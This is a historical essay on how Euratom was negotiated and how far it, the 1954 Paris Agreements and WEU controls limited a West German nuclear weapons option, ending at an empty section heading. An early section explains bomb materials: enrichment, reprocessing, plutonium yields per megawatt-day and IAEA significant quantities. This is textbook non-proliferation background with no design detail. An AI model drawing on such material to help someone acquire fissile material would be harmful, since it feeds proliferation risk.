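# Euratom and the West German nuclear weapons option

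## West Germany's nuclear position before Euratom

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) under a treaty of 25 March 1957 to develop nuclear power together. They put their nuclear materials under common rules of supply, ownership and inspection, but exempted materials for defence from inspection. France needed this exemption because it was already working on an atomic bomb, which it tested in 1960. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on its territory, and it never built any.

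Historians still argue about whether Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor from 1949 to 1963, wanted a bomb. Geppert and Löttel (2025), in *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen*, describe two schools. Most scholars think he reluctantly accepted abstention as a condition of joining the West, while a smaller group believes he worked secretly to make West Germany a sovereign atomic power. Both schools assume that he favoured a German bomb as such, which Geppert and Löttel doubt because they find no firm proof of it in the documents. Euratom's share of the credit for the outcome also depends on what West Germany possessed, lacked and had promised before the Six began to negotiate.

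### The two bomb materials

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split when hit by neutrons and release enough new neutrons to keep the splitting going. Weapon builders have relied on uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium, also appears in the treaties of the period but has played little part in arsenals.

Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so enrichment plants have to separate them by their slight difference in mass. In the 1950s the large plants did this by gaseous diffusion, pumping a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers that the lighter molecules passed through a little faster. Uranium enriched to a few per cent uranium-235 is enough for most power reactors, while weapon designers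 prefer about 90 per cent. In 1956 the American enrichment plants used about 12 per cent of all the electricity generated in the United States, according to Skogmar (1999), in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so it has to be made in a reactor. While the reactor runs, uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs some of the neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 within days. The used fuel contains this plutonium mixed with leftover uranium and highly radioactive waste. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium chemically, which is possible because plutonium and uranium are different elements. Reprocessing needs heavy shielding and remote handling, but far less electricity than uranium enrichment. Operators who want plutonium for weapons remove the fuel early, because long exposure builds up plutonium-240,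 an isotope that makes a bomb harder to design.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects civil nuclear material worldwide, plans its work around the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb. It sets this amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture, and a skilled designer can use less. The Nagasaki bomb held about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

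A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes roughly one gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of heat. A 40-megawatt reactor, small by power-station standards, therefore makes about 8 kilograms in 200 days at full power. An enrichment plant whose waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235 must process about six tonnes of natural uranium to collect 25 kilograms of the isotope.

Controlling bomb material can amount to controlling bombs, because the plants that make it are large and expensive, and inspectors can weigh what enters and leaves them. Weapon design is harder to control, since a government can hide a small design team and train physicists openly. But a state that lawfully owns a reprocessing plant and a store of separated plutonium has already done the slowest part of the work, even if it accounts for all its material. Inspectors can then do little more than give warning. Analysts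 call a country that has the materials and skills for a bomb, but no bomb, a threshold state.

### What the occupying powers banned

In the early 1950s, West Germany had experienced nuclear physicists but lacked nuclear material and plants. In *The Germans and the Nuclear Question*, Krieger (1995) traces the wartime uranium project from December 1939, when the physicist Werner Heisenberg reported that a uranium bomb was possible. In February 1942 the scientists could not tell the Nazi leadership how to build one quickly, and the leadership gave priority to other weapons. The project's reactor came close to a self-sustaining chain reaction in April 1945 but lacked enough uranium and other materials. Almost all the physicists who led civil nuclear research in postwar Germany had worked on the project.

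The Allied Control Council, the four-power body that governed occupied Germany, passed two laws to prevent a revival of German weapons work. *Control of Scientific Research* (1946) prohibited applied research of a wholly or primarily military nature, and *Prohibition of the Manufacture, Import, Export, Transport and Storage of War Materials* (1946) covered the weapons themselves.

After 1949 the United States, Britain and France supervised the new Federal Republic through the Allied High Commission, whose restrictions extended well into civil nuclear work. According to *Fifty years of German nuclear legislation*, a history of the country's atomic law, they banned the production of uranium and thorium metal and the construction of reactors without exception. West Germany therefore could not have produced plutonium, even if its government had wanted to.

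This ban has no clear end date. West Germany became sovereign in May 1955, and Skogmar treats the treaties of that settlement as the point when significant nuclear work became possible. But the German Atomic Energy Act did not expressly lift the restrictions until 1 January 1960. Bonn had already set up a ministry for atomic affairs in October 1955. By then West Germany was ten years behind, and Skogmar notes that it had no uranium resources on its territory, so it needed a foreign partner.

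In 1952, before the settlement of 1954, the Six signed a treaty for a European Defence Community (EDC), which would have placed West German troops in a common European army. Under Article 107, a British minister told the House of Commons in March 1954, an exposed area such as West Germany could produce atomic weapons, or fuel suitable for them, only with the Community's unanimous approval (Hansard 1954). Negotiators had also agreed that producing less than 500 grams of nuclear fuel a year would not count as a contribution to weapons, according to the text the US State Department published from its 1952 telegrams. At 500 grams a year, West Germany would have needed sixteen years to accumulate the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA defines as a "significant quantity".

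The French parliament rejected the European Defence Community (EDC) treaty in August 1954. Skogmar counts the atomic clauses among the reasons, because influential people in Paris believed that the treaty would prevent France as well as West Germany from building a bomb.

### The 1954 undertaking

Nine governments met in London from 28 September to 3 October 1954 to find a new way to rearm West Germany. The resulting Paris Agreements of 23 October ended the occupation and brought West Germany into NATO. They also turned the 1948 Brussels Treaty alliance into Western European Union (WEU), a defence pact of the Six and Britain.

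Adenauer made his offer at the conference's ninth full session, on 2 October. A paper in the National Security Archive, a Washington collection of declassified documents, quotes the verbatim record, in which he renounced the manufacture of atomic, biological and chemical weapons "quite voluntarily", and not because his country lay in a strategically exposed zone. He thus dropped the reasoning of the EDC treaty but kept its result. The paper notes that he did not limit the promise to German soil. A working group then drew up the formal declaration, in which the Federal Republic undertakes not to manufacture such weapons "in its territory", and this narrower wording entered the treaty.

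The renunciation may not have been fully voluntary. According to Schrafstetter's *The Long Shadow of the Past*, the Western allies demanded it as a condition of rearmament and NATO membership. In a speech to his party's executive on 11 October, quoted by Geppert and Löttel, Adenauer gave more palatable reasons. He said that a hydrogen bomb cost ten million dollars, more than West Germany could afford, and that there was no "shadow" of discrimination because Belgium and the Netherlands had joined in the renunciation. However, the protocols record a renunciation by West Germany alone.

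Protocol III, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (1955), contains West Germany's promise on atomic weapons, and an annex defines the terms. An atomic weapon is any weapon that contains or uses nuclear fuel or radioactive isotopes and can cause mass destruction, injury or poisoning. The definition also covers any part or material "especially designed for, or primarily useful in" such a weapon. Nuclear fuel includes plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium-235, including uranium-235 in uranium enriched above 2.1 per cent.

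The annex opens by excluding from these definitions all apparatus, installations and substances used for civilian purposes or for scientific, medical and industrial research. Without that exclusion, the definitions would cover much of a nuclear industry. The annex also covers only factories "earmarked solely" for weapons production, so a reprocessing plant that served power reactors would not have been covered. Plutonium that was lawful in a civil laboratory would have been unlawful in a warhead. The promise therefore depended on what the owner intended to do with the material, which is hard for an outsider to check.

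Protocol IV made a WEU Agency for the Control of Armaments responsible for the checks. Its staff came from the member states, and its director answered to the WEU Council. The Agency could examine budgets and statistics, and it could visit production plants, depots and forces on the mainland of Europe, except those under NATO authority, which NATO inspected itself. It had a right of free access on demand, but its inspections were to be irregular tests rather than routine, and national officials could take part. The most important provision for atomic material was Article X, which directed the Agency's controls to finished weapons and their components, "and not to processes", and excluded materials for civilian use.

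On paper, the WEU's Agency for the Control of Armaments was a strong check on the assembly of nuclear weapons but almost useless as a check on material. Its inspectors could look for a bomb factory, but they had no mandate to count the plutonium in civil plants. By the time there was a weapon component for them to find, most of the work on a bomb would have been over.

Adenauer's promise did not cover three things, the first of which was possession. In November 1954 the Labour MP Sydney Silverman put it to Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, that apart from the ban on manufacture, West Germany was as free as any other member to hold and use these weapons. Eden did not dispute this. He replied that NATO and the WEU would know in advance of any proposal to equip German forces with atomic weapons, and that the North Atlantic Council would have to approve it unanimously (Hansard, 1954).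 Any one ally could therefore block such a plan, but Adenauer had not renounced possession.

Schrafstetter and Krieger agree that the undertaking covered only weapons built on German soil, so West Germany could legally have bought a bomb or helped to make one in another country.

Civil research was the third opening, and here the allies did try to limit quantities, though by a side agreement. In London the British suggested raising the old limit on nuclear fuel to 1,000 grams. According to the US State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the United States Delegation*, Adenauer refused a fixed figure because he had no experts with him, but he was willing to hold production for five years to a "reasonable amount", which experts would define. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation with British, French, and German Embassy Officials* (1954) records that Heisenberg met American,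 British and French officials in Washington on 27 October and repeated the pledge not to make atomic weapons. Sir John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's atomic research establishment, questioned him about German plans so that the two sides could arrange a limit. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Heisenberg replied that Germany would develop no weapons programme but wanted a reactor within about two years.

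A 1959 parliamentary question in Hansard gives the resulting estimate for the civil programme as no more than 3,500 grams of plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium-235 in total, whether produced domestically or imported. That is less than half of the IAEA's figure for one plutonium bomb. While it held, this limit was a tighter restraint than the definitions in the protocols, but it had less legal force. Eden described it to the Commons as an undertaking that the chancellor had given to Britain and certain other governments. When Viscount Hinchingbrooke asked whether WEU inspectors would have access to the planned civil plant, Eden gave no direct answer, though Article X had in effect already ruled it out.

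### Did the promise depend on circumstances?

Under the long-established legal doctrine of *rebus sic stantibus*, Latin for "while things stand thus", a state may withdraw from a treaty when the circumstances behind it have changed fundamentally. In his 1966 memoirs, Adenauer claimed that after he declared the German promise, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, walked over to him and said, loudly enough for the whole room to hear, that it surely held only *rebus sic stantibus*, like every declaration in international law. Adenauer wrote that he replied just as loudly that Dulles had understood him correctly, and that nobody else said anything.

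Johann Adolf von Kielmansegg, who attended the meeting as Adenauer's interpreter and military adviser, remembered a different exchange. Dulles thanked the chancellor and showed sympathy for his worries about the future. Adenauer told Kielmansegg to reply that he should first be allowed his twelve divisions, and then they could talk further. Dulles smiled and left. Kielmansegg accepted that Dulles might have used the Latin phrase at another time, but he gave this version almost twenty-five years after the memoirs, so neither man's memory deserves much trust on its own.

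Geppert and Löttel found that the remark does not appear in the official American minutes or in the known diplomatic correspondence of the Americans, the French or the British. There are no German interpreters' notes, because the interpreting was simultaneous. While preparing his memoirs in 1965, Adenauer asked two former aides about the remark. Herbert Blankenhorn could not remember the episode. Walter Hallstein confirmed the gist, but would not say that everyone at the conference had accepted the remark without objection.

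The timing also casts doubt on Adenauer's account. He did not mention any such reservation when he defended the agreements before parliament on 5 October 1954 or before his party six days later. His first documented appeal to the doctrine came in cabinet on 20 July 1956, amid reports that the United States planned to cut its conventional forces and rely more on atomic ones. The earliest conversations Geppert and Löttel found in which he credited it to Dulles took place in the summer of 1960, when he told the story to Charles de Gaulle and to the American ambassador. Dulles had died in May 1959. In October 1961 Adenauer told a cabinet committee that Dulles had made the remark "privately", but in the memoirs Dulles makes it in a loud voice. Adenauer wrote the memoirs while campaigning against the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which threatened to make West Germany's non-nuclear status permanent.

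Skogmar wrote in 1999 that the declaration referred to *rebus sic stantibus*, but the text in the protocols does not. The protocols did allow the WEU Council, by a two-thirds vote, to release West Germany from its limits on missiles, warships and strategic bombers if NATO's supreme commander asked for it. They included no such procedure for atomic, biological and chemical weapons. This may be a sign that the signatories meant the atomic promise to last. It also explains why a chancellor who later wanted a way out had to look for one in general international law.

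Adenauer's two main biographers disagree about what he intended. Hans-Peter Schwarz believes Adenauer never regarded the renunciation as final and consistently wanted German troops to have the same modern weapons as their allies. Henning Köhler thinks Adenauer gave up German atomic weapons for good in 1954, under pressure, and that the line about twelve divisions was idle talk. Köhler also finds it impossible that Dulles, an experienced lawyer, would have offered such an opening. Geppert and Löttel take a position between the two. In their view, Dulles probably gave no public assurance but may have hinted at something in private, since he did not want treaty commitments to restrict NATO more than necessary. On their reading, Adenauer expected his room for manoeuvre to grow and saw no sense in risking sovereignty in 1954 for a vague atomic option.

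This last view fits the evidence best. It also makes the story about Dulles less important than the memoirs suggest. If the doctrine applies to every international promise, as Adenauer himself insisted, it applied to this one whether or not anybody mentioned it in London, and a remark by one foreign minister could not have widened it. Adenauer wanted the anecdote for a political purpose, as proof that the Americans had expected West Germany to be released from its promise one day, but nobody has found a record of that expectation.

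### France starts weapons work

France made no promise like the German one. Protocol III provided only that, once states that had kept the right to produce atomic weapons passed the experimental stage of production on the European mainland, the WEU Council would set their permitted stocks by majority vote. Pierre Mendès France signed the protocol as prime minister on 23 October 1954. On 26 December he called ministers, officers and scientists together to discuss whether France should have the bomb. Participants later disagreed about whether he had decided to build one or only to study it. Skogmar, more cautiously, writes that at the end of 1954 the government opened the way for secret studies of a nuclear weapon and a nuclear submarine.

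The Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the French atomic energy authority, was far ahead of anything in West Germany. It had substantial uranium deposits at home and a programme of natural-uranium reactors that produced plutonium, and it had always kept the weapon option open. But it was still small, about a tenth of the British effort and a hundredth of the American one, and had no enrichment technology. At the end of 1954 the CEA asked Britain for help with an enrichment plant. The British were interested, hoping to sell reactors in return, but American objections forced them to refuse in February 1955. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a senior CEA official who was present, took this as the first sign of American opposition to a French bomb. Skogmar thinks the Americans were guarding enrichment technology more generally.

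In March 1955 the French national defence committee approved some military atomic work but rejected a European nuclear force. It concluded that France could not carry out a complete civil and military programme alone and instructed the foreign minister to seek partners for a European atomic organisation. Secret funds for a nuclear weapon and a submarine followed in May 1955, when the Paris Agreements came into force, along with West Germany's promise not to make nuclear weapons on its territory.

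## Why France kept its military programme and West Germany accepted the treaty

In the spring of 1955, French ministers were looking for partners in atomic energy. Jean Monnet, the French official who headed the European Coal and Steel Community, suggested a similar community for atomic energy. The Coal and Steel Community had run the coal and steel industries of the Six since 1952. It was supranational, meaning that its decisions bound governments and firms without each state's consent. Monnet wanted no national bombs in Western Europe. He thought the American nuclear umbrella protected Europe well enough, Skogmar writes, so the new body should be exclusively peaceful and treat its members as equals. He also expected the plan to pass easily, because the field was too new to have vested interests.

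France had its own atomic agency, the CEA. According to Segers, in *Zwischen Pax Americana und Pakt Atomica* (2006), CEA officials feared losing influence in Paris and expected to get an enrichment plant sooner through bilateral deals. They became more open to a European association only after the Americans blocked British help. The French foreign ministry was keener. An internal note of 14 April 1955 gave two advantages of an association, neither of which required France to give anything up. In the long run it would keep Germany from pursuing atomic work on its own, and in the short run cooperation on enrichment could profit industrialists in both countries.

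Adenauer favoured the idea from the start. Antoine Pinay, the French foreign minister, visited him in Bonn at the end of April. Adenauer agreed to atomic cooperation in principle without consulting his scientists or industry, although he knew that France had begun to prepare a military programme. But he gave an evasive answer when Pinay offered a joint enrichment plant. He instructed his delegate to the conference of the Six at Messina in June to treat atomic energy as the most important item.

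The ministers at Messina agreed to study both an atomic community and a common market, and gave the work to a committee under Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister. Louis Armand of the CEA, who led the atomic side, kept military uses out of his draft to avoid disturbing public opinion. But at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, on 6 September 1955, Pinay told Spaak privately that France would not give up military use under any condition, because its parliament would never accept a community that prevented it. This account comes from Spaak's memoirs, but it fits his later conduct, since he treated French privileges as a condition of any treaty.

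### The moratorium proposals

Monnet opposed any exception for military use. He had left the Coal and Steel Community and founded the Action Committee for the United States of Europe, a group of party and trade-union leaders that included the heads of the French and German socialist parties. On 18 January 1956 the committee called for a community that would buy and own all nuclear fuel and allow only peaceful use, so no member could lawfully obtain enough for a bomb. The German Social Democrats supported the plan because it would have barred both France and West Germany from making nuclear weapons.

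Douglas Dillon, the US ambassador in Paris, warned Washington on 3 February that a demand to renounce atomic weapons could destroy Euratom's chances in France. He thought the damage would be worst if the French saw the demand as an American idea. Monnet agreed that the Americans should keep out of the argument, but he insisted that every member should renounce the bomb for good.

On 6 February René Mayer, Monnet's successor at the Coal and Steel Community, and the French ambassador told Dulles that France would never agree to give up atomic weapons permanently if others had them. Dulles suggested a moratorium instead, under which countries without atomic weapons would agree not to make any for about five years while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate the weapons' abolition.

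Christian Pineau, the new French foreign minister, proposed a moratorium himself when the Six met in Brussels a few days later. France would need about five years to build and test a weapon anyway, so a ban that began in 1956 would have expired at about the time the first French bomb was due, and the CEA could have spent the interval preparing for it. On 15 February the West German cabinet agreed that nobody could expect the atomic community to confine itself to civil use.

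Spaak's committee finished its report in April 1956 without taking a position on weapons, which the delegates considered a matter for their ministers. On 26 April Spaak wrote to the ministers to propose a compromise in which members would not make or test weapons for five years. In Skogmar's account, Euratom would then vote on whether they regained the right to make them. This was much riskier for France than Pineau's idea, since its partners could have voted against restoring that right.

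The State Department had its own reason for liking the moratorium. In a telegram of 24 May it told its embassies that a pause would delay German complaints of discrimination and requests to end the WEU ban on producing atomic weapons. It also instructed them not to say so. Yet the memorandum that American diplomats gave to the Six at about the same time, which Skogmar quotes from a French version, included much of this reasoning.

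When the foreign ministers met in Venice on 29 and 30 May, the West Germans demanded that any military work come under the same inspection as civil work, but they did not insist on equal rights to make weapons. French diplomats concluded that Bonn would join Euratom without military parity, which removed France's main reason to offer a moratorium.

The French National Assembly debated Euratom from 5 to 11 July 1956. Guy Mollet, the Socialist prime minister, declared that Euratom would not hinder the French military programme, because France would carry out no test explosion before January 1961 in any case. The deputies backed Euratom by 332 votes to 181.

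Mollet had kept the five-year delay, but only as a French statement about France's own timetable. No treaty clause required it, and the partners would not vote when it ended. France exploded its first bomb in February 1960, eleven months before the date he had given.

### Why Strauss fought the supply monopoly

France also wanted some control over West Germany's nuclear industry. Segers argues that it could largely achieve this through a Euratom monopoly on trade in nuclear material. Under the Spaak committee's plan, producers in the Six would have to sell their material to Euratom, and users would have to buy from it. Of the Six, only France and Belgium had known uranium deposits. West German firms hoped to buy fuel directly from the United States or Britain, but under the plan they would have depended on a common agency for it.

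Franz Josef Strauss, whom Adenauer made minister for atomic affairs in October 1955, led the resistance. On his instructions, the West German delegation refused to approve Armand's draft in November. Much of his case was economic. He told American officials in May 1956 that the monopoly was absolutely unacceptable and would lead to socialism, and that private firms should be able to own nuclear material. He also wanted Britain involved because he thought little of continental expertise. Without the British, he said, Euratom would consist of "five blinds and one half-blind", the half-blind one being France.

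Ludwig Erhard, the economics minister, and much of German industry agreed with him. They saw the scheme as an attempt to impose French state planning on them. They also distrusted the inspections it would bring, since French experts might learn about German technology while France kept its own knowledge secret by calling it military.

Skogmar writes that Strauss also admitted in private that he wanted to keep the weapons option open for Germany, and that private ownership and direct deals with suppliers suited this purpose better than a monopoly. This is true of material that West German firms might one day produce themselves, because under a monopoly a common agency would have first claim on it. The argument is weaker for imports, since the American government attached its own peaceful-use conditions to the fuel it supplied. Spaak believed that Strauss mainly wanted to stop France from gaining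 a privileged position. The two motives are hard to separate, because that privilege was the right to make weapons.

### The American agreement Bonn could not get

Strauss's position depended on West Germany having an alternative to Euratom. If it could get reactors, fuel and know-how directly from the Americans, it had little reason to submit to a European agency. Washington could therefore weaken him by withholding a bilateral agreement, and members of his own government asked it to do something similar.

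Heinrich von Brentano, the West German foreign minister, asked Dulles in September 1955 to come out clearly for a European atomic community. On 20 October Carl Friedrich Ophüls, the West German ambassador in Brussels, went further and urged the State Department to make plain that a bilateral deal would offer no advantages over Euratom. Four days later Washington told its embassy in Bonn to make sure opponents of Euratom could not use the prospect of American help against it. Strauss and Brentano then received a secret note to that effect.

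American officials had their own reasons for supporting Euratom. A State Department paper of December 1955 warned that if European integration failed, nothing would hold back Germans who wanted to exploit East-West tension for nationalist ends. In January 1956 Dulles told President Eisenhower that a community with inspection powers would make military uses easier to control and tie Germany more firmly to Western Europe. Mayer told Dulles in February that the key to Euratom was American unwillingness to make a bilateral agreement with the Germans.

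Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission and was no relation of the German minister, at first distrusted the project because of France's role in it, but by late April he had come to support it. He promised Monnet and Maurice Faure, a junior minister in the French foreign ministry, that Euratom would receive more material and information than individual countries could get. When Franz Josef Strauss visited Washington in May, he remarked that he had heard two conflicting American views, one for Euratom and one for a looser scheme that included Britain. The US embassy in Bonn thought he had gone to find out how firm the American preference for Euratom was. He would gain if the Americans granted even part of his request and lose nothing if they refused.

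In June 1956 the United States concluded a bilateral agreement with France while drawing out its talks with West Germany. This favoured the country that was openly keeping its right to make a bomb. But French support for Euratom was in doubt before the July debate, whereas the Americans could expect West Germany, without other suppliers, to give in eventually. The policy did not change Strauss's mind, but it made his alternative look less and less realistic to his colleagues.

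### How Bonn gave way

On 13 July 1956, two days after the French debate ended, the *New York Times* reported that Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, planned to cut American forces by 800,000 men, mostly overseas, and rely more on atomic weapons. Adenauer was alarmed. He reasoned that East Germany had more than 250,000 men under arms, whom the Soviets could use to start something like a civil war. With few conventional troops left, the Americans would have to either stand by or start an atomic war, and he expected them to stand by. He thought a West German army without atomic weapons would be "cattle for slaughter".

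Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company later that month. Adenauer blamed the Americans for this too, because they had withdrawn their funding for the Aswan Dam at the last moment.

Adenauer first responded by looking beyond Euratom to the WEU, which he wanted to turn into a political organisation with a common foreign policy. This would bring in Britain and reduce Europe's dependence on Washington. Segers adds that Adenauer also saw the WEU as a way for West Germany to acquire atomic weapons within the terms of the Paris Agreements. In a speech in Brussels on 25 September about the future of European integration, he hardly mentioned the negotiations on Euratom and the common market.

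On 17 September the French minister Maurice Faure was in Bonn for talks on Euratom with Adenauer, Brentano and Walter Hallstein, the state secretary in the foreign ministry. Towards the end he remarked that the Paris Agreements forbade West Germany to produce atomic weapons but not to possess them. If the political situation required it, he said, Germany would have to be equipped with them as well. Eden had already accepted the legal point in 1954, but Faure was now presenting German possession as a possible French policy. He named no weapon or date, and his condition left the decision with France and its allies. Adenauer responded with his worries about the Radford plan, and Faure assured him that France wanted closer cooperation in arms production.

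Segers thinks the French deliberately linked defence cooperation with Euratom to win concessions. If so, the concessions did not come immediately. When Mollet came to Bonn on 29 September, Strauss again rejected both the monopoly and common ownership, though the two governments announced that they would examine a European armaments community.

Meanwhile Monnet's allies were trying to influence Chancellor Adenauer. Max Kohnstamm, Monnet's adviser, told Franz Etzel, the German vice-president of the Coal and Steel Community's executive, that every delegation except the German one supported central supply. Adenauer listened to Etzel, who advised him on 27 September to move towards the French position. On 16 October Adenauer made Strauss minister of defence, which took the monopoly's chief opponent out of the atomic ministry.

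A conference of foreign ministers on 20 and 21 October failed, mainly because France and West Germany could not agree on the common market. Adenauer seemed ready to accept changes to the whole project, and on 24 October he told Erhard to promote a free-trade area among the WEU countries. Brentano urged him to reach a settlement instead, and wrote that he would take no initiative on the WEU until the future of Euratom and the common market was clearer. On 30 October Adenauer assured the US ambassador, James Conant, that he would make concessions on Euratom, and added that Strauss was now busy with other things.

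A briefing paper of 3 November shows that the cabinet had by then accepted the monopoly on two conditions. The Six would review it after four years and continue it only by a qualified majority, and users had to be free to buy elsewhere if Euratom could not supply them or charged abusive prices.

Adenauer travelled to Paris by night train on 5 November. British and French paratroops had landed in Egypt that day, and the Red Army was crushing the Hungarian uprising. During the night his party learned that Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, had sent threatening letters to London and Paris. When the Germans reached Mollet's office in the morning, the French government seriously feared a missile attack on the city.

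The French minutes record that Adenauer said the time had come for the states of Western Europe to unite "against America". He asked Mollet whether the United States would intervene if the Russians attacked France and Britain. Mollet had the question put to Washington, and Dulles replied evasively. Adenauer then advised Mollet to call off the Suez operation. That afternoon Eden telephoned to say that he had already given way to American pressure for a ceasefire. According to Pineau's memoirs, Adenauer advised Mollet to accept, and added, "And now we must make Europe!"

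Soon afterwards the two leaders approved compromises on Euratom and the common market. Robert Marjolin, a French official, and Karl Carstens, a German official, had drafted them in advance. The Euratom text gave West Germany the right to buy elsewhere in case of shortage or abuse, and a weaker version of the review it had asked for.

The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to close the deal that day. But the West German cabinet had conceded the principle of the monopoly before Bulganin wrote his letters, and the text was ready before Adenauer boarded the train. This sequence weighs against Segers's view that the crisis was decisive.

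### Who should own the material

Ownership of fissile material remained unsettled. On 13 November Mollet urged Adenauer to accept the American model, under which the government owned all such material. The Americans wanted Euratom to own it because the Six had decided not to forbid military use, and they saw common ownership as a guarantee that fuel from the United States would be used only for peaceful purposes. France supported them to secure American deliveries.

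Adenauer replied two months later, on 14 January 1957, that the Six should try to persuade Washington that it did not matter whether Euratom held the title. When Spaak visited Washington on 8 February, he called the permission for military uses "unfortunate but politically indispensable" to win support from the moderate right in France. Gerard Smith, Dulles's adviser on atomic affairs, said that his government was unhappy about the ownership question but had never made common ownership a condition of cooperation.

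Adenauer, who faced criticism in cabinet and from the nuclear industry, intervened personally when the heads of government met in Paris on 19 and 20 February. They agreed that Euratom would own only special fissile materials, the treaty's term for plutonium-239, uranium-233 and uranium enriched in uranium-235 or uranium-233. Natural uranium, which German firms expected to buy in large amounts, stayed out of common ownership. The Six signed the treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957.

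### What did Adenauer want from it?

Adenauer's remarks in cabinet suggest a motive he did not state in public. On 5 October 1956 Strauss complained that Euratom was more of a sacrifice than an advantage for West Germany. According to the minutes, Adenauer replied that he wanted to use Euratom to obtain, "by the fastest route", the possibility of producing nuclear weapons. On 21 February 1957, the day after the Paris summit, he dismissed legal doubts by saying that the German renunciation of military use "could be revoked at any time".

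Geppert and Löttel also found an extract from the minutes of 19 December 1956, copied in the defence ministry, in which Adenauer says that Germany should demand to make nuclear weapons on its own soil. On 18 January 1957 the chancellery asked all recipients of the minutes to exchange that page, and the official version does not contain the sentence. Geppert and Löttel suspect that somebody recognised the remark as a liability.

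Segers takes such statements at face value. He concludes that Adenauer moved towards the French position in the autumn of 1956 chiefly because he wanted atomic weapons, and that his reasons were not directly connected to the Euratom talks. This explains why a chancellor who disliked the monopoly accepted it just as the French were holding out the prospect of military cooperation. It can also explain his interest in the WEU, as another way to get the weapons.

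The chronology is a problem for this reading. Adenauer had backed an atomic community since April 1955, and in January 1956 he overruled reluctant ministers, citing the importance the Americans attached to it. Both decisions came before the Radford plan and Faure's hint. Euratom was also poorly suited to producing a German bomb, since a common agency would control the supply of material and own any plutonium. It could help only if France chose to share its military work, and in autumn 1956 Faure had promised nothing definite.

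Adenauer had good reason to make the treaty sound more useful than it was when he made the two remarks. On 5 October he was answering Strauss, who cared about the weapons option, and in February he was answering ministers with legal objections. This cannot fully explain his remarks, because he made the December one while complaining about West Germany's dependence within NATO, when he was not trying to win support for a treaty.

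Geppert and Löttel see Adenauer as a chancellor who refused to rule the bomb out but had no programme for getting it. In his papers and the minutes of the Federal Defence Council, a cabinet committee, they found no serious discussion of whether a German weapons programme was feasible, how long it would take or who would protect the country in the meantime. They also suggest that he distrusted his own countrymen too much to want them to have such weapons for their own sake, though they admit they cannot prove this influenced his decisions. The lack of discussion is stronger evidence, because a leader who intended to build a bomb would at some point have had to ask what it required.

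In January 1957 Elim O'Shaughnessy, a diplomat at the US embassy in Bonn, gave a third explanation. He reported that the concession on the monopoly was "dictated by political motives", above all Adenauer's drive for Western unity, and that the Germans were not at all persuaded that the monopoly served their own interests. He added that Bonn regarded integration as a way to make German policy more influential rather than as a limit on independent action.

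The concession came a few days before the Paris meeting, where O'Shaughnessy placed it. His phrase "Western unity" also obscures Adenauer's position in Mollet's office, where he wanted Europe to unite because he no longer trusted the Americans. With these corrections, O'Shaughnessy's account explains West Germany's signature better than a plan for a bomb does. The common market was also a reason. Skogmar thinks an agreement on Euratom was probably a precondition for the market, which mattered more to West Germany than to France. By giving way on nuclear supply, Adenauer could gain something unrelated to weapons.

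Adenauer's wish for a nuclear weapons option helps explain why he tolerated the inequality with France. France could go on building a bomb inside Euratom, while West Germany remained bound by its 1954 undertaking. Adenauer told his ministers that this undertaking was revocable, so he probably did not expect the difference to last.

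## How the treaty controlled nuclear material

West Germany could not get out of the Euratom rules as easily as Adenauer thought it could revoke the 1954 undertaking. Only a unanimous vote of the Council, made up of ministers from the six member states, could change the rules, so any of the other five governments could block a change.

The *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (1957) controls nuclear material through separate chapters on supply, safeguards and ownership, but it does not forbid members to make nuclear weapons. Safeguards are the declarations, accounts and inspections that help officials detect nuclear material diverted from its permitted use. The rules cover special fissile materials, ores and source materials (natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium). The Euratom Commission, an executive body independent of the governments, applied the rules, and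 a Court of Justice ruled on disputes.

### The Supply Agency

The supply chapter set up an Agency with a right of option, or first claim, on all ores, source materials and special fissile materials produced in the six member states. The Agency also had the sole right to conclude supply contracts, whether the material came from inside or outside the Community. A West German utility that wanted Canadian uranium could not contract directly with a Canadian mine.

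Users had to tell the Agency periodically how much material they wanted, in what form, from where, for what use, by when and at what price. Producers had to offer their output to the Agency before they used, sold or stockpiled it, though a firm that both mined ore and made metal could choose at which stage to offer it. The Agency then told users what was on offer and how much others wanted, and invited orders. It had to fill every order unless a legal or material obstacle prevented it. If orders exceeded supply, it had to divide the material in proportion to them. For example, if two utilities ordered 60 and 40 tonnes and producers had only 50 to sell, the utilities would get 30 and 20.

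The Commission appointed the Agency's director-general, issued directives to the Agency and could veto its decisions. A firm could appeal to the Commission against the Agency's actions, and the Commission had a month to decide.

Euratom's Supply Agency knew what each buyer meant to do with the material. But Article 52 barred it from discriminating between users on that basis, unless the use was unlawful or broke conditions laid down by a supplier outside the Community. So the Agency had to treat a French order for weapons work like an order for a power station. It could presumably have refused a West German order for weapons work on the grounds that the 1954 undertaking made that use unlawful. However, Article 52 does not define "unlawful", and the undertaking covered only manufacture on West German territory.

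### Ways round the monopoly

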